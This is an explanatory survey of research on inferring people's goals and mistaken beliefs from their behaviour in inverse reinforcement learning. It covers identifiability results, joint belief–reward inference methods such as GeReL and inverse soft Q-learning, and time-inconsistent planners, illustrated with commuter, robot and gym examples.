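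Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that preferences can be impossible to identify even when beliefs are correct. They studied the economists' version of a Markov decision process, in which a person repeatedly chooses among a few actions and the economist cannot see some of the influences on each choice. Choice frequencies reveal only differences in value between actions. From the commuter's habits, an economist can infer that the road looked about four points better to her than the bridge, but not how good either route looked on its own.

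With two actions, choices reveal one difference in value between the actions for each state, but there are two unknown rewards. Magnac and Thesmar found that the economist must first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences, and the person's present and future utility for one reference action. The data then determine the utilities of the other actions.

When beliefs are also unknown, choices leave far more undetermined. With ten states and two actions, the choice frequencies supply ten numbers, but there are twenty rewards to find. Each of the twenty state-action pairs also has a believed distribution over ten next states, which takes nine numbers to describe. Beliefs therefore add 180 unknowns, for a total of 200.

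### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Everything so far has assumed that people choose what looks best to them, perhaps with some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption too. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that determines how the person acts on their goals, including biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. The observer sees the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and tries to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

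An observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what a person would do in every state has nothing more to learn from watching. The person's behaviour is still compatible with any goal, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the same policy whatever the reward function is.

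This would be a curiosity if a preference for simple explanations removed it, as happens in much of science. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and researchers pick a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They find that some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. Applied to the commuter, they are:

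- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces her usual behaviour regardless.
- She gets 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The absurd splits are close to the minimum length. Describing each one takes little more than a record of her policy, and no split that fits can have a much shorter description, because anyone who has its planner and reward function can compute the policy from them.

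Preferring simpler accounts also does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. In any sensible account, the commuter wants to arrive soon and dry and plans fairly well. We can reverse the sign of every reward in that account and add a step to the planner that reverses it back. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but it describes a woman who wants to arrive late and soaked and tends to choose actions that defeat those goals.

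These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language that gives the sensible account the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code, which is reasonable. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones. Such an account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. The argument is plausible, but the reversed account is a problem without it, because even if the sensible account were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple.

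Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the absurd splits are still close to the simplest. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the explanation that the woman wants nothing, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the explanation that she likes whatever she does.

The practical consequences could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. For any policy a machine follows, there is some possible reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The observer cannot rule out any reward function, including this one, so the machine's policy could be that far from the best.

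People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

### Does it help to know how a person reasons?

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, reply that the negative result applies only when the reasoning process is unknown. They model a person's feedback as $C(R, M)$, where $R$ is the reward function, $M$ is the person's model of the world and $C$ is the process that combines them. An observer who can choose any $C$ can make any $R$ fit the feedback. But if $C$ is fixed, for instance as maximising expected reward, each pair of $R$ and $M$ determines what feedback to expect, and many pairs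 will not match the feedback observed.

They are right about the scope of the theorem, but fixing $C$ is not enough to separate beliefs from goals. In the bridge example, the pairs (0.1, 100) and (0.001, 10,000) give the same route choices even though both people maximise expected reward.

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper has a more striking case. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her three kings and two tens beat anything he could have except four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites. In both cases Alice reasons correctly from her beliefs to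 her action, so an observer who knows $C$ still can't distinguish a goal from its reverse.

A fixed $C$ does provide a reason to collect different data. If Alice sees that Bob's cards are weaker than hers, she will call if she wants money and fold if she wants him to win. The wheel test works the same way for the commuter. If the planner were unknown, neither test would reveal the person's goals, because people might reason one way when the cards are hidden and the opposite way when they are visible.

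The observer also has to assume the right decision rule $C$. Suppose somebody knows that a bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing, but takes a detour because she gives that risk a hundred times its proper weight when she decides. An observer who assumes that she maximises expected reward will wrongly attribute the detour to a false belief or a strange goal.

Gong and Zhang concede that the ambiguity remains, and say that also having to learn the person's transition model makes it worse. Their method starts from assumed probability distributions over goals and beliefs. These assumptions help determine which pair of goals and beliefs it returns from those that fit the person's choices.

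### How much a wrong transition model can distort a goal

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids this ambiguity by assuming a transition model. In an earlier proof, Skalse and Abate set aside small errors in that model because they presumed the damage would be limited. They examined small errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and could not guarantee that the damage would be limited.

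Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions picked at random are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed transition model is wrong anywhere, by any amount, an algorithm based on any of the three standard behavioural models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one, so in the worst case the inferred function is no closer than a random guess would be.

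The cause is an ambiguity that is harmless while the transition model is right. The commuter's reward for crossing is −4 if the bridge holds and −104 if it collapses, which averages −14 at her believed 1 in 10 chance of collapse. Rewards of −9 and −59 also average −14, so she would make the same choices with either pair. The two averages differ at any other probability.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid where anyone who leaves on one side comes back on the other. On firm ground, a person moves exactly as intended. On slippery ground, an attempt to go right leads straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one person gains 1 point for any move with a rightward part and loses 1 for any move with a leftward part. Another loses 1 for moving straight right but gains 2 for each diagonal move to the right,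 with the signs reversed for moves to the left. If both believe the ground is slippery, trying to go right is worth 1 point to each of them, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and they behave identically. On firm ground, the first should go right and the second left.

An error in the discount factor has the same effect. Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does not have this effect, because an algorithm based on Boltzmann rationality still ranks all policies correctly when $\beta$ is wrong.

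How much a small error about a person's beliefs matters depends on that person's goals. In a single choice, the error in an action's value is the error in the probability times the difference in reward between the outcomes. If an observer puts the commuter's believed risk at 0.099 instead of 0.1, the observer misjudges the value of crossing by a tenth of a point. The same error in probability would produce a ten-point error only if the commuter considered a collapse 10,000 points worse than a safe crossing. Small errors are therefore dangerous mainly when the stakes are enormous, although they can also add up over a long series of steps.

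The standard of proof is also strict, because one bad pair of reward functions, however contrived, is enough to fail a behavioural model. Under the same standard, Skalse and Abate show that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward tolerates small errors in the observed policy, and estimating a policy from a limited number of observations will produce such errors. Their theorem rules out a guarantee against large mistakes but does not show that such mistakes are typical.

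One possible remedy is to consider only reward functions of a certain kind, which excludes contrived ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that such restrictions can remove particular negative results but leave the general theory of which errors a model tolerates largely unchanged. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters, because discounting then cannot change which policies are optimal. But Skalse and Abate imply that this guarantee holds only if the true reward function belongs to the chosen set.

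### Assumptions that make the answer unique

An observer can separate a person's beliefs from her goals if he makes strong enough assumptions. The usual assumption is that her beliefs are correct, which is among the easier ones to check. He can ask her what she expects, or look for behaviour that correct beliefs would rule out.

Economists have separated beliefs from payoffs in studies of competing firms. A firm's decision to open a shop depends on its profits and on what it thinks its rivals will do. If a variable affects a rival's profits but not the firm's own, it can change the firm's decision only through the firm's expectations. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, explains that such a variable lets economists test whether firms' beliefs about one another are correct. If they also have reliable estimates of the beliefs at two values of the variable,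 they can recover beliefs and payoffs in full. The survey reports a study that used this method and found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. Assuming unbiased beliefs would have made competition look substantially less important than it was.

The notice at the footbridge would serve the same purpose if it changed only the commuter's beliefs, but randomising who sees it cannot guarantee that.

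The survey describes another approach, in which An, Hu and Xiao (2021) drop rational expectations and assume instead that payoffs and believed transition probabilities stay the same over time. When a decision problem has a fixed end, behaviour still changes as the end approaches, and those changes are enough to recover the beliefs. For problems without an end, they have to assume that people have correct expectations about at least one of the variables.

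Choices sometimes identify part of a person's goal but not the rest. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much effort to spend on learning about their options. In its simplest case, an economist can recover one component of utility under weak assumptions, even if people's prior beliefs are wrong and the economist does not know them. Without knowing those beliefs, the economist can recover another component only in part. If the economist can identify all the utilities, the beliefs can be inferred from the choices. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem is a positive result for people who compare short stretches of behaviour, but it assumes a specific form for those comparisons.

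| Assumption | What it makes possible | Can an observer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs are correct | Inferring the goal from behaviour, given a model of how she chooses | Yes, by asking her or by finding a variable that affects only her expectations |
| She thinks a coin or wheel is fair | Measuring how much she values an outcome | Largely, by swapping the winning sides and seeing whether she minds |
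| A prize is worth the same to her whatever happens | Measuring her beliefs from bets | Not from her choices between bets |
| She maximises expected reward | Ruling out arbitrary planners | Inconsistent choices can refute it, but consistent ones cannot rule out a reversed goal with a reversed planner |
| A notice changes her belief and not her goal | Seeing which choices depend on the belief | Only in part: randomising shows that the notice had an effect, not that it left her goal alone |
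| Her payoffs and beliefs stay the same until a deadline | Recovering her beliefs from how her behaviour changes | In part, by asking her what she expects at several dates |
| Her true reward function belongs to a restricted set | Excluding contrived goals | Only if her behaviour fits nothing in the set |

Some of the assumptions that an observer cannot test from choices are more doubtful than others. Few people would believe that a commuter wants to get soaked and fails every morning, and an observer loses nothing by rejecting that explanation. But reasonable observers could disagree about whether she considers a fall as bad as losing 100 minutes or 10,000. To settle that, an observer needs the wheel, the notice or her own account of what she expects.

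## Inferring a person's goals and mistaken beliefs together

An observer who doubts that the commuter is right about the bridge can treat her transition model as a second unknown. He then looks for the combination of a reward function $R$ and a believed transition model $T$ that best explains what she does. Each combination implies a policy $\pi_{R,T}$, usually through the noisy-rationality model, and the best one makes her observed actions most probable:

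$$(\hat R,\hat T)=\arg\max_{R,\,T}\ \sum_{(s,a)}\log \pi_{R,T}(a|s).$$

The sum covers every observed action $a$ and the state $s$ in which she took it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the same problem with $T$ fixed at the true transition model.

Once $T$ can vary, an algorithm can explain unusual behaviour without inferring unusual goals. It can infer that the walker thinks she would slip on the shortcut, rather than adding a bonus for the road to her rewards. But both explanations fit her choices equally well, so deciding between them requires other information or assumptions. Researchers have assumed that the person is an expert, used tasks whose rewards they already knew, or started from assumptions about which goals and beliefs are likely.

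### Learning about the world from an expert

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* sets the problem up in its most general form, with separate parameters for the person's rewards, her beliefs $T_A$ and the real dynamics $T$. The probability of an observed trajectory is then a product over its steps:

$$\prod_t \pi_{R,T_A}(a_t|s_t)\;T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

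The first factor is the chance that she would choose the action, given her rewards and beliefs. The second is the chance that the action would have the result it did. The algorithm starts with a guess for every parameter, calculates how a small change in each would alter the long-run value of every action, and adjusts the parameters to make the observed trajectories more probable.

Herman and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from fewer demonstrations. Experts avoid bad places, so recordings of them contain little direct evidence of what happens there, but the avoidance is itself evidence. The researchers tested this on a grid based on a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time in open terrain but only 30 per cent in forest. If a simulated expert walks around the forest, that suggests forest is hard to cross. Using such evidence, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations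 than methods that estimated the dynamics only from the recorded moves. It also did better when the researchers transferred what it had learned to another satellite image.

The hint is reliable only if the expert is right. In the experiments, $T_A$ was set equal to $T$, so the simulated expert had complete knowledge of the true dynamics. Assuming the same of the commuter could mean treating her mistaken belief about the bridge as fact. She never crosses it, so the data would contain no safe crossings to contradict her.

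### Finding the beliefs first

Reddy and colleagues allow for the person's beliefs to be mistaken, and they infer her beliefs and goals in two stages. They first watch her do tasks whose rewards the researchers know, and infer her beliefs from her actions. They then hold those beliefs fixed while they infer her goal in a new task. The known rewards serve the same purpose as the commuter's bet on the wheel, since an observer who knows $K$ can work out $p$.

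Economists use the same strategy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study in which Anderson and colleagues infer how professional tennis players think serve direction affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers can treat the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it), and they also restrict the form that the players' beliefs can take.

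The first stage is unlike ordinary learning of a transition model, which uses records of what happened after each action. Those records describe the real world, and what the person expected may never have happened. Only her choice of actions is evidence of her beliefs. The algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, uses them as follows:

1. It gives each task $i$ its own table or network of action values, $Q_i(s,a)$, and gives all the tasks a single transition model $T$.
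2. It turns the action values into choice probabilities $\pi_i(a|s)$ by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, and calculates how probable they make the person's actions.
3. It checks whether someone with beliefs $T$ and the known rewards $R_i$ would arrive at those action values. The mismatch is
$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big],$$
where $V_i(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q_i(s,a)}$.
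4. It adjusts the action values and the transition model together to reduce
$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\ \text{observed}} \log \pi_i(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

The first part of this cost is small when the action values predict what the person did. The second part, weighted by $\rho$, is small when the beliefs attributed to her would justify those values. When there are too many states to check, the algorithm checks a random sample of them.

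One task is rarely enough to identify a person's beliefs. If she has only steered towards one target, the algorithm can explain anything she does by assuming she believes all her actions lead straight there. A second target in a different place rules that out, because the same beliefs have to explain her behaviour in both tasks. In the earlier example with ten states and two actions, her beliefs involved 180 unknown numbers. Each task with known rewards supplies ten, so inferring her beliefs without restricting what they could be would take at least eighteen tasks.

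Restricting the beliefs reduces that number. One restriction Reddy and colleagues tried assumes that the person knows which moves are possible but may be confused about which button produces which move. This assumption helped when a simulated person had the same buttons mixed up everywhere, but gave uneven results when the confusion changed from place to place.

In another simulation, a person steering towards a target ignored inertia. She thought the arrow keys set her speed, when they actually set her acceleration, so she kept overshooting. The algorithm correctly inferred her mistaken belief.

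The researchers tested the second stage on a simulated person with scrambled controls. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the person's rewards when it used the true dynamics, but succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred in the first stage. A variant of the method from Herman and colleagues, which had to infer rewards and beliefs at the same time, beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but it then usually has difficulty learning the right beliefs.

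### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

They also tried the first stage on people. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The researchers had explained the rules, so they could treat the players' goal as known. Each of the nine landing sites was a separate task, and each player made five unassisted attempts at each.

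The algorithm chose among only 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed, by estimating how much weight each setting deserved. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. The players' actions made the most sense in a game slower than the real one, which is consistent with how they crashed, as though they were underestimating gravity.

The researchers then used this result to help the players. Each time a player pressed a key, the software computed where the craft would have gone in the slower game and took the real action that came closest to sending it there. Everyone played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried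 out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The improvement is convincing even with twelve people, because each played with and without the help. The improvement is weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs about physics. A player who knows exactly what the craft will do but reacts too slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought. The help also slowed the craft by 30 per cent on average, which probably makes it easier to land whatever the player believes. A third condition in which the software only slowed the craft would have shown how much the model of the players' beliefs added.

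The researchers knew from the start what each person wanted, so the study did not test whether the learned beliefs help an algorithm infer a person's goals. Their evidence for that comes entirely from simulated people. The two-stage method also depends on the person holding the same false belief in both stages. That is reasonable for the controls of one machine, but it would be hard to give the commuter several tasks involving her bridge in which her goal was certain.

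### Learning both from ratings

Gong and Zhang tried to avoid relying on known rewards. They also used ratings of a robot's behaviour instead of demonstrations, because non-experts can provide ratings.

In their main example, a robot vacuum slips on hardwood floors and may get stuck there. It cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. Its owner doesn't know about the slipping and gives it a low rating, but she would have given it a high one if she had known. An algorithm that assumes she does know could infer that she wants the robot to go into the living room even if it gets stuck. Ratings can also be too high. If the robot gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans it, an owner who thinks it is designed to clean one room at a time may be pleased.

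Their method, which they call GeReL, assumes that a rater first works out what she would have the robot do, given her goal and her beliefs about it. She then rates the robot by how closely it follows that policy. For a trajectory with $n$ steps, the predicted rating is

$$g = g_{\max}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{R,T}(a_i|s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the highest rating she can give. If her policy gives the robot's first action a probability of 0.9 and its second 0.4, the product is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, which makes three points out of five. Taking the $n$th root stops long trajectories from scoring badly just for being long. GeReL treats her actual rating as this number plus random noise.

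The formula explains the vacuum owner's low rating, because under her beliefs the robot should have gone into the living room. The formula is less plausible when several actions are equally good. If the owner doesn't mind whether the robot starts with the kitchen or the hall, her policy gives each a probability of at most a half. The formula then predicts at most half marks for that step, but most people would probably give full marks for either.

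GeReL starts from prior distributions, which describe how likely different rewards and beliefs are assumed to be before any ratings are given. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each state, and the weights have a normal prior. For the rater's beliefs, Gong and Zhang use a Dirichlet prior, because the chances of the possible next states have to add up to one. Its parameters work like a tally of imagined outcomes. A tally of nine safe moves and one slip puts the chance of slipping at about 10 per cent, and a few surprising ratings could change that estimate. A tally of 900 and 100 gives the same average, but it would take many more ratings to change.

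The exact distribution over goals and beliefs after the ratings come in is too complicated to compute. GeReL approximates it with a simpler distribution $q$, made of a normal distribution for the reward weights and Dirichlet distributions for the beliefs, and adjusts $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\text{ratings}\mid R,T)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term favours goals and beliefs that predict the ratings. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. This is called variational inference, and one run goes as follows:

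1. The robot performs randomly generated behaviours and the person rates them.
2. The algorithm draws a sample of reward functions and transition models from $q$.
3. For each pair, it computes the policy the person would expect and the ratings she would give.
4. It shifts $q$ towards the pairs that came close to her actual ratings, allowing for the penalty.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until $q$ settles.

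### Reversed controls

The first test used a simulated rater and a robot on a grid of 49 squares, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one version, the rater thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. In the other, she had all four directions mixed up, expecting "up" to move the robot left, for example. Gong and Zhang compared GeReL with a variant of Herman and colleagues' method and with two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs about the actions were correct. The table gives the distance of each estimate from the truth.

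| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Variant of Herman and colleagues' method | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed at the truth | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

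When the rater believed that up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. A rater who wants the robot at the top and thinks the controls are reversed will approve when it goes down. An algorithm that assumes she understands the controls will infer that she wants it at the bottom.

It is less obvious how GeReL could avoid this conclusion. Halfway up a tall building, somebody who wants to go up in a lift but thinks its buttons are reversed will press "down", and so will somebody who wants to go down and understands the buttons, so nobody could tell them apart by the button they press. The grid's edges make it easier to tell raters apart. If the robot is in the top row and the rater wants it in the top left corner, she will approve of "left" but not of "down", which she thinks would send it into the upper edge. A rater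 who understands the controls and wants it in the bottom left corner would approve of both.

GeReL recovered the false beliefs almost exactly and cut the reward error by roughly half compared with methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct. But the simulated ratings came from a reward function and a false belief, with normally distributed noise, much as GeReL assumes. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can work when its model of the rater is accurate, but it provides little evidence about whether people rate robots that way.

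### A coffee robot with an umbrella

Gong and Zhang then ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A robot had to fetch coffee from a café and deliver it to an office. If it was raining, the robot could use an umbrella to stay dry, but it might then spill the coffee. One group saw a robot on wheels and the other a humanoid. The researchers recruited 20 people for each group and kept 12, after removing those who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes.

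Before seeing the robot at work, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. The group with the humanoid robot believed more strongly than the group with the wheeled robot that an umbrella would make spilling more likely (3.58 against 2.92, p = 0.047). They also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). However, the researchers had set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill. Participants then rated seven demonstrations.

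GeReL inferred from these ratings that the humanoid group expected more spilling and cared more about the robot getting wet, as they had said in the survey. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared less. One possible reason is that people who feared a spill were less enthusiastic about the umbrella. An algorithm that used the humanoid's true, low spill rate would then infer from their reluctance that they didn't mind the robot getting wet.

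This result is striking, but the evidence for it is thin. Only one survey question measured what participants really wanted, and the difference in beliefs barely reached statistical significance. GeReL succeeded only in putting two groups in the right order on two measures, which random guessing would do one time in four. The robot's appearance also changed both what people believed and what they cared about, so the study did not isolate the effect of a false belief, which the trial with slippery ground tried to do.

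Seven ratings per person are also very few for a problem of this size. The robot's world has six yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, which makes 64 possible states. Ratings of seven short episodes can't show what a person believes would happen in all of them, so much of the inferred answer must have come from the priors.

### How much the starting assumptions decide

More ratings would not necessarily make the priors less important, as the bridge example shows. Suppose an observer has learned from watching the commuter that $pK = 10$. Before he started, his best guesses were that she knew the true risk of 0.001 and that she would lose 100 points in a fall. The second guess is right, but the product of the two is 0.1, which is too low by a factor of 100.

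If he is equally unsure of both guesses, and his uncertainty about each follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, he will divide the correction equally, raising both guesses by the same factor. The pair he finds most probable is $p = 0.01$ and $K = 1{,}000$. He concludes that she overestimates the risk tenfold, and he himself overestimates tenfold how much she minds a fall.

His estimate of her goal started out right and ended up wrong. If he were twice as unsure about her belief as about her goal, he would settle on a risk of about 0.04 and a cost of about 250. He would get the right answer only if he were certain of $K$ from the start. In the method from Reddy and colleagues, the known rewards provide that certainty.

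GeReL has a further difficulty with cases like this because it uses separate distributions for the goal and the beliefs. These can't represent the link between the two here, where a higher $p$ must be paired with a lower $K$. Approximations of this kind also tend to concentrate on one explanation and understate how many others would fit.

Different kinds of data help more than larger amounts of the same kind. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can identify a person's rewards, up to a constant, after seeing her act in two environments whose transition laws differ enough. But the person has to know how both environments work, so the result would apply to the commuter only if she were right about two bridges.

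### Harder tasks and other uses of known rewards

*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) extended joint inference to more complex tasks and to comparisons between clips, the kind of feedback used in RLHF. In one example, a delivery robot can cross a street safely, but its user wants it to take a distant footbridge because she thinks the robot is bad at avoiding people.

The method, PrefBias, represents both the reward function and the person's beliefs with neural networks that also estimate their own uncertainty. It models her choice between two clips as depending on the rewards in them and on how probable she thinks the behaviour is. It alternates between updating its estimates of her rewards and of her beliefs, and it selects clips to ask her about for which her estimated beliefs and the robot's model make the most different predictions. This is a sensible way to choose questions, because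 her answers are most informative about her beliefs where those beliefs would change what she expects.

Gong tested PrefBias with simulated people on two navigation tasks, a modified lunar lander, and two simulated walking robots. PrefBias earned more of the true reward than PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons without modelling beliefs, and about as much as an algorithm that received the true reward directly. PrefBias uses the robot's estimate of the true dynamics as its prior for the person's beliefs. That should work well when her mistakes are small, but the bridge example shows how such a prior can lead the robot to attribute part of a large mistake to her goal.

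More recent work has tended to avoid inferring goals and beliefs from the same choices. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. This works without a theory of why people act badly, and it can handle poor planning as well as poor execution. The model came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. It mainly requires later behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a model trained on people who overestimate the risk of old bridges could misread somebody who underestimates it.

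*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes the person's beliefs as given. Its model specifies how likely she thinks each possible trajectory is, given what she observes, so only the rewards are left to infer. Anyone using the model must still find out what those probabilities are. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the learning system, rather than the person, has the wrong model of the world. It shows that this adds an error to the learned reward beyond the usual error from limited data.

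Inverse reinforcement learning already works on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters. They report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But a preference function doesn't represent drivers' beliefs about the roads separately from their preferences.

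## Inconsistent beliefs and wrong expectations of one's own choices

The commuter's belief about the bridge is wrong but coherent, because a single transition model with a 1 in 10 chance of collapse describes it. Methods for inferring beliefs and goals together all search for a model of this kind. Some people's beliefs fit no single model because the odds they give depend on how the question is asked.

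Suppose a man has the same goal as the commuter, losing 1 point a minute and 100 for a fall, and the road now takes 13 minutes. A survey asks which route he prefers. If it mentions only that the bridge might collapse, he puts the chance at 6 per cent. If it adds that the cause might be rot, flooding or overloading, he can picture each of these and puts the chance at 12 per cent, although he agrees that nothing else could cause a collapse. He expects to lose 10 points on the bridge after the short question and 16 after the long one, so his preference changes from the bridge by 3 points to the road by 3 points.

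An observer who wants to explain both answers with one belief $p$ and one cost $K$ needs

$$4 + pK < 13 \quad\text{and}\quad 4 + pK > 13,$$

which is impossible. A liking for the road would not help, because it would change the 13 by the same amount in both.

An algorithm that ignores the wording will still produce an estimate of $pK$. Under the logistic choice formula with $\alpha = 1$, the man follows his current preference 95 per cent of the time. If half the questions are long, he picks each route equally often, and the algorithm infers that $pK = 9$. If four in five are long, he picks the road 77 per cent of the time, and it infers about 10.2. The estimate changes with the share of long questions, even though he responds to each wording in the same way in both surveys.

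An observer who treats the question's wording as part of the state could fit the data perfectly by inferring that the man enjoys the road more after a long question. But a navigation system that used this inference would choose his route based on how someone phrased the request.

Beliefs can change and still be coherent. Someone who thinks tails is "due" after several heads revises their estimate of the odds with every flip, but all of these estimates follow from one false model, in which earlier flips affect later ones.

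### Plans that people abandon

People also make mistakes about what they themselves will do. A common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay $d$ counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ sets how steeply the value falls. With $k = 1$ per day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so from a distance the person prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind.

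Exponential discounting, the $\gamma^t$ in the value function, never produces such a reversal, because each extra day takes off the same proportion. It is the only form of discounting with this property, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out. They give the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 a step after that. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

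$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1.$$

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$ and going home is worth 0, so they go home.

A naive planner does not foresee this change of mind, so she buys the membership, goes home and loses a point. A sophisticated planner foresees it and never buys. Neither exercises, although both thought at the start that buying and exercising was the best plan. A fine of 2 points for skipping the gym would make both go, but only the sophisticated planner would see a reason to ask for one.

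An observer who assumes exponential discounting and correct foresight will misread both planners. The observer will conclude that the naive planner likes buying memberships, since she gets nothing else for her money, and that the sophisticated planner thinks exercise isn't worth the effort, although without discounting exercise would leave her 13 points better off.

Skalse and Abate show that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about the rewards of people who discount non-exponentially to identify their correct optimal policy. The gym example suggests why. A person who gets no benefit from exercise would also stay away, and would also go home if somebody gave her a membership. If she and the sophisticated planner both always take the action that looks best at the time, nothing they do at this gym distinguishes them.

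### Inferring a weakness as well as a goal

Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for false beliefs and for abandoned plans. It uses the Boltzmann formula, with noise parameter $\alpha$, and gives an action $a$ the value

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

Here $U$ is the reward function, $d$ is how far ahead the person is imagining, and $a'$ is what she expects to do next. A naive planner predicts $a'$ at delay $d+1$, as if she would still weigh rewards from today's distance. A sophisticated planner predicts it at delay 0, as she will weigh them when she gets there. The person may also be unsure about the world, such as whether a shop is open, and she updates her beliefs as she walks.

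Five unknowns therefore describe a person: her beliefs, her rewards, the discount rate $k$, the noise $\alpha$, and whether she is naive, is sophisticated, or does not discount at all. Before considering her steps, the researchers treated all values within set ranges as equally likely. They used Bayes' rule to score each combination on a grid of values by how probable it made those steps.

The model's test case is a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a moment later, so a doughnut can offer a larger immediate reward than another lunch but a smaller total reward.

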